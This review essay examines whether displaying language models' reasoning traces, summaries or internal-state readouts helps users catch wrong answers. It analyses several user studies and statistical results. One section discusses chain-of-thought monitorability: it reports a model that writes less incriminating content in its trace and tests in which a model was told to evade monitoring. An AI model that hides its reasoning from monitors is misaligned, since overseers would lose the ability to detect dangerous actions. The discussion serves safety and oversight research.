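*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights but evaluated only their final answers. OpenAI charged for the internal reasoning but never released it, and the summaries were often empty. The paper calls such a summary "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest", with nothing reliable to score. Companies withhold full traces partly to stop competitors from training on them. So when a summary doesn't mention a hint,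 an outside tester can't tell whether the hint was missing from the trace or was left out when the trace was summarised.

### Computation that never becomes text

Even a full trace omits whatever the model computes without writing it down. A model produces each token by passing numbers through a series of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it has to write something. A "looped transformer", also called a recurrent-depth model, passes the numbers through some of the layers more than once, so it can compute more between tokens and needs to write down fewer intermediate steps.

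On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used this technique in Astra, which it was about to release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, from 2023, could do little in one step, so *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki also said that traces might become harder to monitor, but for reasons that did not depend on such design changes. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design as of October.

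Critics mostly saw traces as a way for developers to catch AI agents doing something dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

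OpenAI's release-day *Safety overview* (2026) did report that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of hidden codes. It also described Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architecture changes improve reasoning without text, as does a base model that predicts text better. OpenAI expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more intelligent. These findings support the critics' view that design matters and Pachocki's view that it is not the only cause, but they do not establish how much of Astra's decline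 in monitorability came from looping.

A short trace has become harder for ordinary users to interpret, because the question may have been easy or the model may have done more of the work without writing it out. Any current model can answer a question about two painkillers with little written reasoning, so the trace may reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

### Showing the model's internal activity

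One alternative is to measure something inside the model and show users the result. In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built such a display for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The display tracks six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

For each trait, the researchers instructed the model to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others. They averaged the model's internal values, or activations, over each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *v*. During a chat, they take the activations *a* at the end of the user's message and compute

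score = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|²,

which measures how far the model's current state lies along that direction. The score is available before the reply begins. A circular chart shows all six traits, and a second panel shows how one of them has changed over the conversation.

In the experiment, 246 people in the United States had two ten-minute chats. No one saw a display during the first chat. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 to the full display, which changed after every message. Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the internal scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error in the first chat was 0.6 to 0.7.

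In the second chat, people with either display made smaller errors than people without one, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36). When Karny and colleagues compared ratings with the model's average scores over the whole conversation, people with the changing display made smaller errors than people with the fixed chart, by a similar amount (*d* = 0.32). Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, though they were no better at it.

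The main weakness of the experiment is that Karny and colleagues scored participants against the same readings that the display had shown them. They reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, not copy a single reading, but someone who roughly remembered the chart would still have had an advantage. One participant ignored the display and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating because its replies seemed kind, while the internal score averaged −0.38. The researchers count this as a large error by the participant, but the reading could also be wrong, because they had validated the scores against instructions that asked for more or less of each trait, not against how empathetic people found the replies.

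The six traits also describe the model's manner, not whether its answers are correct. The person who suggested combining ibuprofen and naproxen might see a high sycophancy score and suspect that the model was simply agreeing with them, but they still wouldn't know whether the combination is safe. The experiment did not test whether such scores help people reject wrong answers.

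## Experiments on telling right answers from wrong ones

Only experiments with users can show whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people reject wrong answers. Four such experiments, published between November 2025 and May 2026, tested reasoning text from language models on science exam problems, hiring decisions, moral judgements and simple questions of fact. The experiment with exam problems was the only one that both compared a real reasoning trace with an answer alone and counted how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

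### Science problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an argument about physics, chemistry or mathematics but could not work out the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them eight problems from the Indian engineering entrance exam. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger pool. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and the other four saw it with, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, and arguments on both sides. Participants judged whether the answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee.

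The paper concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Testing this takes both acceptance rates, *R* for right answers and *W* for wrong ones. One of the paper's tables gives accuracy and "recall", which is another name for *R*, but not *W*. Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of *R* and 1 − *W*, and so

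*W* = 1 − (2 × accuracy − *R*).

For the trace, accuracy was 60.4% and *R* was 76.0%, which makes *W* about 55%. Another table gives *W* as 54.0%. The table below shows both values.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 60.5% |
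| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The two versions differ slightly, probably because one of the paper's tables leaves out a person in most groups. Its percentages fit groups of 23 or 24, while the reported percentages fit groups of 24 or 25. The difference reverses the trace's effect on wrong answers, from a rise of two points to a fall of 0.2.

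Neither version fits "persuasive but not informative" very well. A purely persuasive display would raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but people with the trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and roughly the same share of the wrong ones. The phrase better suits the one-sided explanation, which raised both rates, though it too raised acceptance of right answers more. According to the paper's introduction, traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its results, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and lower with the trace, at 41.9%.

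The groups are too small to show that the trace helps, either. Each rate rests on about 100 judgements. If all of them are treated as independent, the rough 95% range for the rise in acceptance of right answers is 2 to 28 points. For wrong answers, the range runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14, so people shown the trace could be accepting many more errors or many fewer. The true ranges are probably wider, because each person contributed four judgements to each rate. Palod and colleagues did not test the difference between the trace and the answer alone. They compared every other display with the two-sided arguments, and found no significant difference between the trace and those arguments in accuracy or in either acceptance rate.

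Better evidence of persuasion comes from asking participants after each judgement whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of traces, 64% of summaries, 72% of two-sided arguments and 83% of one-sided explanations, even though the model that wrote the one-sided explanations was never given the trace. The published percentages also imply that participants accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they called a trace helpful, compared with 53% and 22% when they called it unhelpful.

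So people who felt that a trace had helped them could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who found a trace unhelpful were more suspicious of the answer. Their suspicion was slightly justified, since 56% of the answers with such traces were wrong, compared with 45% of the others. The order of the questions weakens this evidence, because someone who has just rejected an answer may call its trace unhelpful for that reason alone.

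Participants also said beforehand whether they knew how to solve each problem. People who said they knew the answer were most accurate with the answer alone (80%) or a summary (79%) and did worse with the trace (64%). People who could not solve the problem did worst with the answer alone (47%) and best with the trace (59%). Cognitive load theory predicts such a reversal between experts and beginners, but few participants claimed to know an answer. Two of the percentages for this subgroup, 61.5% and 76.9%, match 8 and 10 judgements out of 13.

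### Arguments for and against

For the two-sided display, a model wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. The paper's example uses the same integral as its example trace and summary. The case in favour works through the integral and reaches the AI's answer. The case against lists possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, which would lead to a different option. The AI's solution contains none of these mistakes, because its answer was right. Readers might therefore learn something from how specific the objections are, because the model may identify the real error when the answer is wrong but has to invent hypothetical ones when it is right.

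In Palod and colleagues' study, the two-sided arguments and the trace produced the same accuracy. With either display, people accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 6 points for the answer alone. The paper nevertheless calls the two-sided arguments the only display that "genuinely improves" people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It also describes them as the only display with which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, but the summary did both too.

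The statistical support is modest. Accuracy was significantly higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and acceptance of wrong answers was significantly lower with them than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither p-value would stay below 0.05 after a standard correction for the four comparisons made on each outcome. The seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers relative to the answer alone was not significant (p = 0.156).

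The clearest difference was in overall acceptance: people accepted 57% of answers with the two-sided arguments and 65% with the trace. Which is better depends on the stakes. In the earlier tax example, one answer in twenty is wrong and rejecting a right answer costs £40. With two-sided arguments, users would accept about 7 fewer of every 100 wrong answers than with the trace, but they would also reject about 7 more of every 100 right ones. Leaving reading time aside, the trace would do better with the original £500 penalty for accepting a wrong answer, and the two-sided arguments would do better only if the penalty were above about £780. These estimates are very uncertain because the groups were small.

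Two-sided arguments also resemble a simple debate between agents, except that here a single model wrote both sides and nobody replied to the objections.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

Users often have relevant information that the assistant lacks. For example, the person with the headache may have taken a cold remedy an hour ago and not thought to mention it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this situation using a hiring task with 752 participants.

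Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 20 candidates, each rated from 1 to 5 for education and for experience. For the next 20 candidates, they also saw a rating for personality fit. The AI, a Gemini model, never received that rating, and the researchers told participants so. A formula determined which candidates were good hires, with weights of 1.5 for personality fit, 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people with two ratings and less accurate than people with three. Agreeing with the AI more often was therefore generally sensible for the first 20 candidates but unwise for the next 20.

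For every candidate, participants decided once on their own and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and they earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. While they waited for the recommendation, 250 people saw only a spinner, 250 saw brief reasoning and 252 saw extensive reasoning. In the paper's example, the brief reasoning has about 60 words and the extensive reasoning about 180.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
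|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first half to second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had information that it lacked, but among people who saw reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less. The differences are statistically significant but small. Over 20 candidates, extensive reasoning led people to agree with the AI about one more time and reduced the improvement in accuracy by about two-thirds of a candidate. "Crowds out" is a strong phrase for this effect, since more than four-fifths of the improvement remained.

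Part of the reduction may also come from how Chen and colleagues measured improvement. They used the difference between the two halves, which shrinks if people do better in the first half, and they note that reasoning modestly improved accuracy there. They also call agreement "trust", although it is a record of what people did. Because they do not report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, *R* and *W* cannot be calculated.

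Gemini's reasoning was too long for the experiment, so the researchers had a model rewrite it, and participants read the rewrites instead of the raw trace. For the extensive version, the researchers asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the writer were still deciding. For the brief version, they asked for the first sufficient line of reasoning and ruled out wording such as "difficult to decide". Both texts are therefore closer to the one-sided explanations in the science experiment than to the reasoning traces there, and the rewriting probably removed any doubts that could have reminded readers that the AI was missing information.

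The brief and extensive texts had similar effects on agreement. This surprised Chen and colleagues, because earlier research on persuasion suggests that more elaborate arguments are more convincing. The words appeared at 20 a second, about five times normal reading speed, so many people may not have read the second and third reasons closely. Even the extensive text was also much shorter than most real traces.

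### Errors in the reasoning and a confident tone

Readers can use an AI's reasoning to spot a wrong answer only if they notice the flaws in that reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI reasoning and asked 800 people in the United States whether they saw any. Each person saw a picture and a short description of one everyday scene, with the AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. A verdict counted as "right" if it matched the majority view of human raters. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: it left out a necessary step, contradicted itself, or included a detail that was not in the scene.

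Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

| Reasoning | Saw an error, verdict right | Saw an error, verdict wrong | Trust, verdict right | Trust, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
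| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Park and colleagues conclude that people examine the reasoning less when they agree with the verdict. People did report more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they did so even when the reasoning was sound. In that case, 27% reported an error when the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% when it was right. Subtracting these false alarms is a crude correction, but it removes most of the difference. For contradictions, the corrected figures are 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one, and for invented details they are 47 and 51. For missing steps, the figure is higher with a right verdict, at 27 compared with 21. People who disliked a verdict may have been more willing to say that something was wrong with the reasoning without being much better at finding the flaw.

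Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. This matters for reasoning summaries, which leave things out by design. However, Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because the researchers asked about "a factual or logical error", and a reader could notice a gap without calling it either. When the researchers asked an AI model a similar question, it identified 31% of the missing steps. After they gave it definitions of the three flaws, it identified 79%, with no increase in false alarms. They did not try the same change with people.

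The researchers varied the tone by having a model add words such as "definitely" and "clear" to some versions of the reasoning, and "might" and "perhaps" to others. With a neutral tone, 38% of people reported an error when the verdict was right and 62% when it was wrong. A confident tone lowered these figures to 31% and 52%, while a hedged tone left them almost unchanged, at 36% and 62%. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, for which fewer error reports would be an improvement. But the confident tone also lowered detection of each of the three types of flaw, most of all missing steps.

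Neither tone changed average agreement or trust by more than about 0.14 of a point on the seven-point scales. These results therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that confident language inflates reliance and that hedging leads to better-calibrated judgements. They do support the claim that confident language made people less likely to report flaws. Confident language was also common in the outputs of six models, the newest from 2024. Words expressing certainty appeared in 23% to 36% of outputs, and words expressing doubt in only 4% to 9%.

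Every participant in this experiment saw some reasoning, so it cannot show whether people would have judged the verdicts better or worse without any.

### A sentence about certainty

An AI's rationale can also include an explicit statement of confidence. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 university graduates six short factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI's answers came with step-by-step rationales, and each participant saw both sound and flawed rationales. Some rationales ended with a statement of certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with a statement of doubt, and some with neither. The rationale appeared with the answer for 23 people and after a short delay for 22. The other 23 had to press a button to see it.

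The experiment changed the rationale but kept the answer the same. In the printed example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California but still concludes, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. They noticed that something was wrong, but rejecting a correct answer like the one about Miami would be a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how a flawed rationale affects acceptance of a correct answer, not whether rationales help people catch wrong answers. One participant said they became warier because the answer seemed right but the reasoning pointed to a different one.

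The single sentence about certainty had a larger effect than the flaw. People accepted 96% of answers after a confident statement, 91% with no statement and 84% after a doubtful one. Their average trust in the information, on a five-point scale, was 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75 respectively. Sun and colleagues attached each kind of statement equally often to sound and flawed rationales, so the statements were unrelated to quality. The answers were also the same in each case, so expressing doubt only made people reject more of them. The same reaction would reduce overreliance if an assistant expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong.

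Acceptance did not differ significantly between the three ways of presenting the rationale. It was 89% when the rationale appeared at once, 95% after a delay and 88% with the button. Groups of 22 or 23 people are too small to show that timing makes no difference, particularly when nearly everyone accepts the answer anyway. The experiment could easily have missed a true difference of six points, which is not much smaller than the effect of a flawed rationale. The paper also does not report how many people pressed the button, so some people in that group may have judged the answer without seeing the rationale.

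According to the paper's discussion, flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did. The experiment did not make this comparison, because every participant either saw a rationale or had a button to open one.

### Why the results differ

In all four experiments, people responded to features of the text that did not reliably indicate whether the answer was right. A sentence expressing certainty raised acceptance regardless of the quality of the rationale, words such as "definitely" made people less likely to report flaws, and laying out three reasons increased agreement with an AI that lacked the most important fact. The results differ on how much the content of the reasoning can protect people from mistakes.

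Whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people spot wrong answers depends largely on whether they can check that reasoning. Anyone who knows that Miami is in Florida can spot the error in a rationale that places it in California, and anyone can compare a description with a picture. A high-school graduate reading R1's solution to an exam problem may be unable to tell which step went wrong, and in that experiment the trace had no clear effect on whether people accepted wrong answers. The MIT Media Lab describes a related result from research on news headlines, in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs less when they were logically invalid, such as when they had nothing to do with the headline. These results fit the account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes, in which explanations reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to find.

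The moral judgements add a complication because participants could reach their own verdict without reading the reasoning. When the AI's verdict went against the majority view, average agreement stayed between 2.1 and 2.8 out of 7, and sound reasoning for that verdict scored no higher than reasoning with a missing step. People who already have a firm opinion may have little use for displayed reasoning, except to find fault with it.

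Seeing the AI's reasoning was associated with better judgement in the science experiment but a smaller improvement in the hiring experiment. Much of the difference comes from whether the AI or the participants knew more. The science participants were only slightly better than chance on their own, so accepting more of the right answers could help them a good deal. In the first half of the hiring task, where the AI was also the better judge, reasoning again brought small gains, and it became a disadvantage only when participants had better information than the AI. Knowing that the AI lacked the personality rating did not fully prevent this, perhaps because weighing three ratings against ten past cases is hard and following the AI's argument was easier.

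The two experiments on tone also found different effects of expressing doubt. It lowered trust and acceptance for questions of fact but had almost no effect on trust or agreement for moral judgements. The factual experiment put an explicit admission of doubt at the end of the rationale, which is harder to miss than the few extra uses of "might" in the moral one. Its participants also saw confident, doubtful and neutral versions in turn and could compare them, whereas each person judging a moral scene saw only one. Asking an assistant a single question is closer to seeing only one version, so the smaller effect is more relevant unless the assistant states its doubt openly.

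## Experiments on reading effort and format

A display that does little to expose wrong answers is hard to justify if it also takes a lot of effort to read. Experiments on effort and format mostly compare how people feel about a display with how well they perform with it, and the two often don't match.

### Ten logic problems with an AI's help

Fernandes and colleagues measured both effort and performance in an experiment with law-school admission problems. In one problem, participants had to choose which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. They had to consult an AI in a chat window at least once per problem before entering their own answer. The AI gave 187 people the answer alone, 189 a summary with the answer, and 183 a full trace with the answer behind a button. It was right on five of the ten problems.

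| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| NASA-TLX workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Average session | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

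The cleanest comparison is between the answer alone and the summary, because OpenAI's GPT-5 produced both. The summary raised trust by about a fifth of a point but did not raise scores. The groups were large enough to narrow the 95% range for its effect on scores to between a loss of 0.37 problems and a gain of 0.22, so at best the summary would help people solve about one more problem in 45.

Even this comparison is flawed, because people with a summary or trace answered extra questions after every problem about how useful the reasoning was, whether it matched the answer, and how confident they were in the AI's answer. They had made 30 such ratings before the trust questionnaire, and judging the AI that often may have changed how much they trusted it. Fernandes and colleagues also do not report how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, so the scores cannot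 be split into *R* and *W*.

People who saw the full trace solved 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer, but the length of the text may not be the reason. GPT-5 does not release its full traces, so the researchers used traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. They chose problems on which the two models did equally well, so a difference in accuracy between the models doesn't explain the result. A difference in style still might. If the smaller model writes more confusing or misleading traces, they could lower scores where GPT-5's own traces would not.

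The other difference is the button that revealed the AI's answer. Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer so that people would first form a tentative view of their own. They argue that this should have raised scores, which would make the measured harm an underestimate, but that depends on people using the pause to think. In written comments, only 38 of the 183 participants described working out an answer and then comparing it with the AI's reasoning, while 65 described mostly taking the AI's answers. Among the 189 who saw a summary, the numbers were 54 and 52, though differences of that size could be chance. Participants could also skip the button and never see the AI's answer, and the paper does not report how many did.

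People who saw the full trace scored closer to the AI's own score of five, beating it by 0.46 problems, compared with 1.18 for people who saw only the answer. The paper's discussion describes the full-trace group as level with the AI, but the paper's own test shows that this group did significantly better than the AI.

Nineteen people described the full trace as a burden. One called the AI's responses "so incredibly long", and another asked it to "dumb it down" and "summarize it to be shorter", in effect requesting what the summary group received. Session times also suggest that people skimmed the full trace. Both groups that saw reasoning answered the same extra questions, but the full-trace group finished eight minutes sooner on average. But the smaller model may have responded faster.

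### Overestimating one's own score

After the last problem, participants estimated how many of the ten they had solved. The researchers offered them an extra 40 pence for an exactly correct estimate. The overestimate is the estimate minus the actual score.

All three groups estimated their own scores at about eight problems. The overestimate was largest with the full trace, almost entirely because that group scored lower. Compared with the answer alone, the trace reduced the score by 0.72 problems and increased the overestimate by 0.70, so people did worse without noticing. This makes the result harder to explain by processing fluency, which would be expected to raise the estimates themselves.

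The correlation between the estimates and the real scores was between 0.07 and 0.10 in every group, too weak to distinguish from zero. The confidence ratings people gave after each problem were only slightly more informative. Average confidence was above 80 on the 100-step slider in every group, although people solved only 55% to 62% of the problems. It was only five to seven points higher on problems they got right than on those they got wrong. The average Brier scores were 0.289 with the answer alone, 0.296 with the summary and 0.342 with the trace, all worse than the 0.25 earned by always reporting 50%.

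People who want one quick answer may also be unable to tell how well they are doing with the assistant's help. If so, they won't learn from experience that a display is hurting them. No group in the experiment worked without AI, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from having an AI at all.

### Why workload ratings disagree

The NASA-TLX totals were similar, but two of the ratings within them differed in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. Frustration was 38 out of 100 with the answer alone and about 29 with either kind of reasoning. Physical demand was 27 with the answer alone, 39 with the summary and 34 with the trace. Fernandes and colleagues do not report tests for these separate ratings, but both differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

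Frustration probably fell because someone stuck on a logic problem who sees only "the answer is 3" has no reasoning to check if they disagree. It's less clear why reading was physically tiring, though the extra sliders and scrolling may be responsible. Ratings of mental demand were nearly the same, at 71 with the answer alone, 75 with the summary and 74 with the trace.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* found a much larger difference. Its 100 participants each looked at five questions about a person, with a list of relevant facts, an AI's answer and some reasoning. One group of 25 saw raw R1 traces. The others saw summaries of those traces in under 100 words, post-hoc explanations, or short step-by-step traces that a program had generated from those facts. On a five-point scale, average frustration was 4.58 for the raw traces and between 2.04 and 2.42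 for the other texts. Participants also rated the raw traces less understandable, at 3.46 out of 5 compared with 4.27 or more for the other texts.

The size of these differences is uncertain. The paper gives average mental demand as 4.65 for raw traces and 2.92 for post-hoc explanations, but reports that the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). With 25 people in each group, a gap that wide on a five-point scale should be clearly significant, so either the averages or the tests probably contain a mistake. The difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries also fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). However, raw traces scored significantly higher than every other kind of text on effort and frustration.

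Both experiments compared full traces with summaries, but only one found a difference. The difficulty of the tasks is a better explanation for this than the R1 experiment's lack of an answer-only group, since the comparison doesn't involve such a group. The law-school problems were hard whatever the AI displayed. In the R1 experiment, the questions were easy and the facts were on the screen, so a long trace was the hardest thing to deal with. People could barely notice 600 extra words during an hour of logic problems, yet find the same 600 words far too long as a reply to a question about when someone changed jobs.

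The instructions also affected how closely people had to read. After each R1 trace, participants rated whether they could follow every step without confusion and whether the reasoning had gaps, which is hard to do after a glance. People solving logic problems could look for the part that named an option and ignore the rest, because they rated the trace only on general points such as its usefulness.

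The traces may also have differed in length. The model with the shortest average traces in *TRACE* is a larger model from the same family as gpt-oss-20b, whereas R1 is known for long traces with many restarts. People in the two experiments may therefore have been reacting to quite different texts.

For a quick everyday question, the R1 experiment is probably the better guide to how reading a full trace would feel, since the question itself takes little effort. But hardly anyone with a headache would read the trace as carefully as those participants had to, and many would skip it.

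### Diagrams, plans and self-contained steps

If long unbroken text is the problem, a better layout might reduce the effort and keep the useful content. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a program that turns R1's traces into diagrams. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides the trace into up to four phases and summarizes each one: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. One diagram shows the phases as coloured blocks, and the other puts them on a timeline where longer phases take up more space. Users can click on a phase to see its parts and eventually the original text.

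Eighteen people used the block diagram, the timeline and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. They answered nine questions about every trace, such as how the model had solved the problem and what share of the text was checking. Median workload on the NASA-TLX was 12.5 out of 100 with the blocks, 15 with the timeline and 20.5 with the raw text. Only the difference between the blocks and the raw text was significant. Of the six ratings that make up the NASA-TLX, only people's ratings of their own performance differed significantly, so the experiment does not clearly show that the blocks were less mentally demanding.

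People described the model's approach somewhat better with the diagrams, but they were no better at judging whether its answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy for a display to make much difference. One problem was to work out how many hair clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most adults can do quickly without a diagram. Time on task did not differ significantly either. People improved most clearly at estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking. Their median error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but the diagrams displayed the correct share.

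A structured view seems more useful for people whose job is to inspect an AI's work. *Atlas* (2026) tested one for the long records that AI agents leave of their actions. Thirteen of 14 participants reported a lower workload with it, and the median NASA-TLX score fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. The remaining participant rated the workload slightly higher and said she needed more time to learn the interface. An engineer who examines such records every day would soon make up the time spent learning it, unlike someone with a single question.

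*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of getting GPT-5 to set out its reasoning, all in text. The plainest version gave the model the question without asking for reasoning, although its reply could still contain steps. Four others asked it to think step by step, make a plan first, split the problem into sub-questions, or start from a general template for that type of problem. The last sampled several attempts and took a majority vote.

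Fifty students each saw one problem in all six formats and looked for errors. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the texts. In the table, an error counts as noticed if a student picked a step as wrong or said they could not tell which step was wrong. False alarms are the same responses to texts without an error.

| Format | Students who found it most helpful overall | Errors noticed | Errors traced to the right step | False alarms |
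|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 |
| Plan first | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| Sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 |
| No reasoning requested | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 |

(Five students saw no difference between the formats.)

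Lim and colleagues conclude that students preferred structured formats but were better served by plain steps. The preference was slight, at 13 votes to 11, and plain steps also had the highest average ratings for being easy to understand and safe to rely on. The difference in finding the faulty step was larger, at 21 of 24 against 12 of 24. The paper reports no significance tests, but a simple one on these counts gives p ≈ 0.01, without correcting for the many possible comparisons. The same test shows no clear difference in false alarms between these two formats (p ≈ 0.4).

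The researchers planted only six errors each for plain steps and for plans, in three arithmetic problems and three logic problems. If the errors in the plans happened to be subtler, plans would look worse than they are. Each student also saw the same problem six times and could compare versions, which a user with a single reply can't do.

Students noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format, but how well they could find the faulty step varied. Finding the step is important for correcting the reasoning, but noticing the error may matter more to a user who only has to decide whether to accept an answer. The students were told to look for errors, and ordinary users aren't, so the formats might differ more in everyday use.

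*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested a format designed to be easy to check. Each step states its goal, assumptions and result, so readers do not have to remember earlier parts of the argument. Clicking on a reference highlights the earlier steps that the current one depends on. Readers who find a mistake can comment on that step, and the model reworks everything after it.

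In the experiment, 37 people used this format and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text. Everyone checked four answers to mathematical word problems, two right and two wrong. On seven-point scales, the new format averaged 5.83 for usefulness and 6.09 for ease of use, compared with 5.43 and 5.69 for the ordinary text. The paper reports that both differences were significant in one-sided tests, which assume in advance that the new format can't be rated worse. In a two-sided test, the difference in usefulness would probably not be significant.

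People's judgements were no better with the new format. They classified 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% with the ordinary text. When they recognised a wrong answer, their feedback led to a correct one 36% of the time, compared with 60% with the ordinary text. Neither difference was significant.

More worryingly, 65% of people with the new format, which was designed for checking, accepted both wrong answers, compared with 44% of people with the ordinary text. The paper's success rate for corrections leaves these people out, because it covers only those who recognised at least one wrong answer (13 of 37 with the new format and 24 of 43 with the ordinary text). The difference could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06), but it doesn't support the idea that the format reduced overreliance.

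One likely reason is length, since self-contained steps have to repeat information. The model's output was about three times as long as the ordinary version, although some of that was formatting code readers did not see. Cognitive load theory predicts both effects, because a reader has less to remember within each step but more text to read. The experiment did not measure cognitive load, so it can't show which effect was larger.

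### What people like and what helps them

In these experiments, a designer who chose the display people preferred would often have chosen wrongly. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people rated the interface from −3 to 3 on practical qualities such as clarity and efficiency. The full trace scored highest, at 1.07, and the answer alone lowest, at 0.89, although people solved fewer problems with the trace. For interest and excitement, both displays that included reasoning scored about 1.3, compared with 0.7 for the answer alone. A company that relied on such ratings could add a full trace and worsen its users' results without users complaining.

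Participants also completed a questionnaire on how carefully they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI. Those who reported doing this more tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18) and to be more confident in general (0.33). Designers therefore can't assume that users who say they check an assistant's reasoning are better at knowing when it is wrong.

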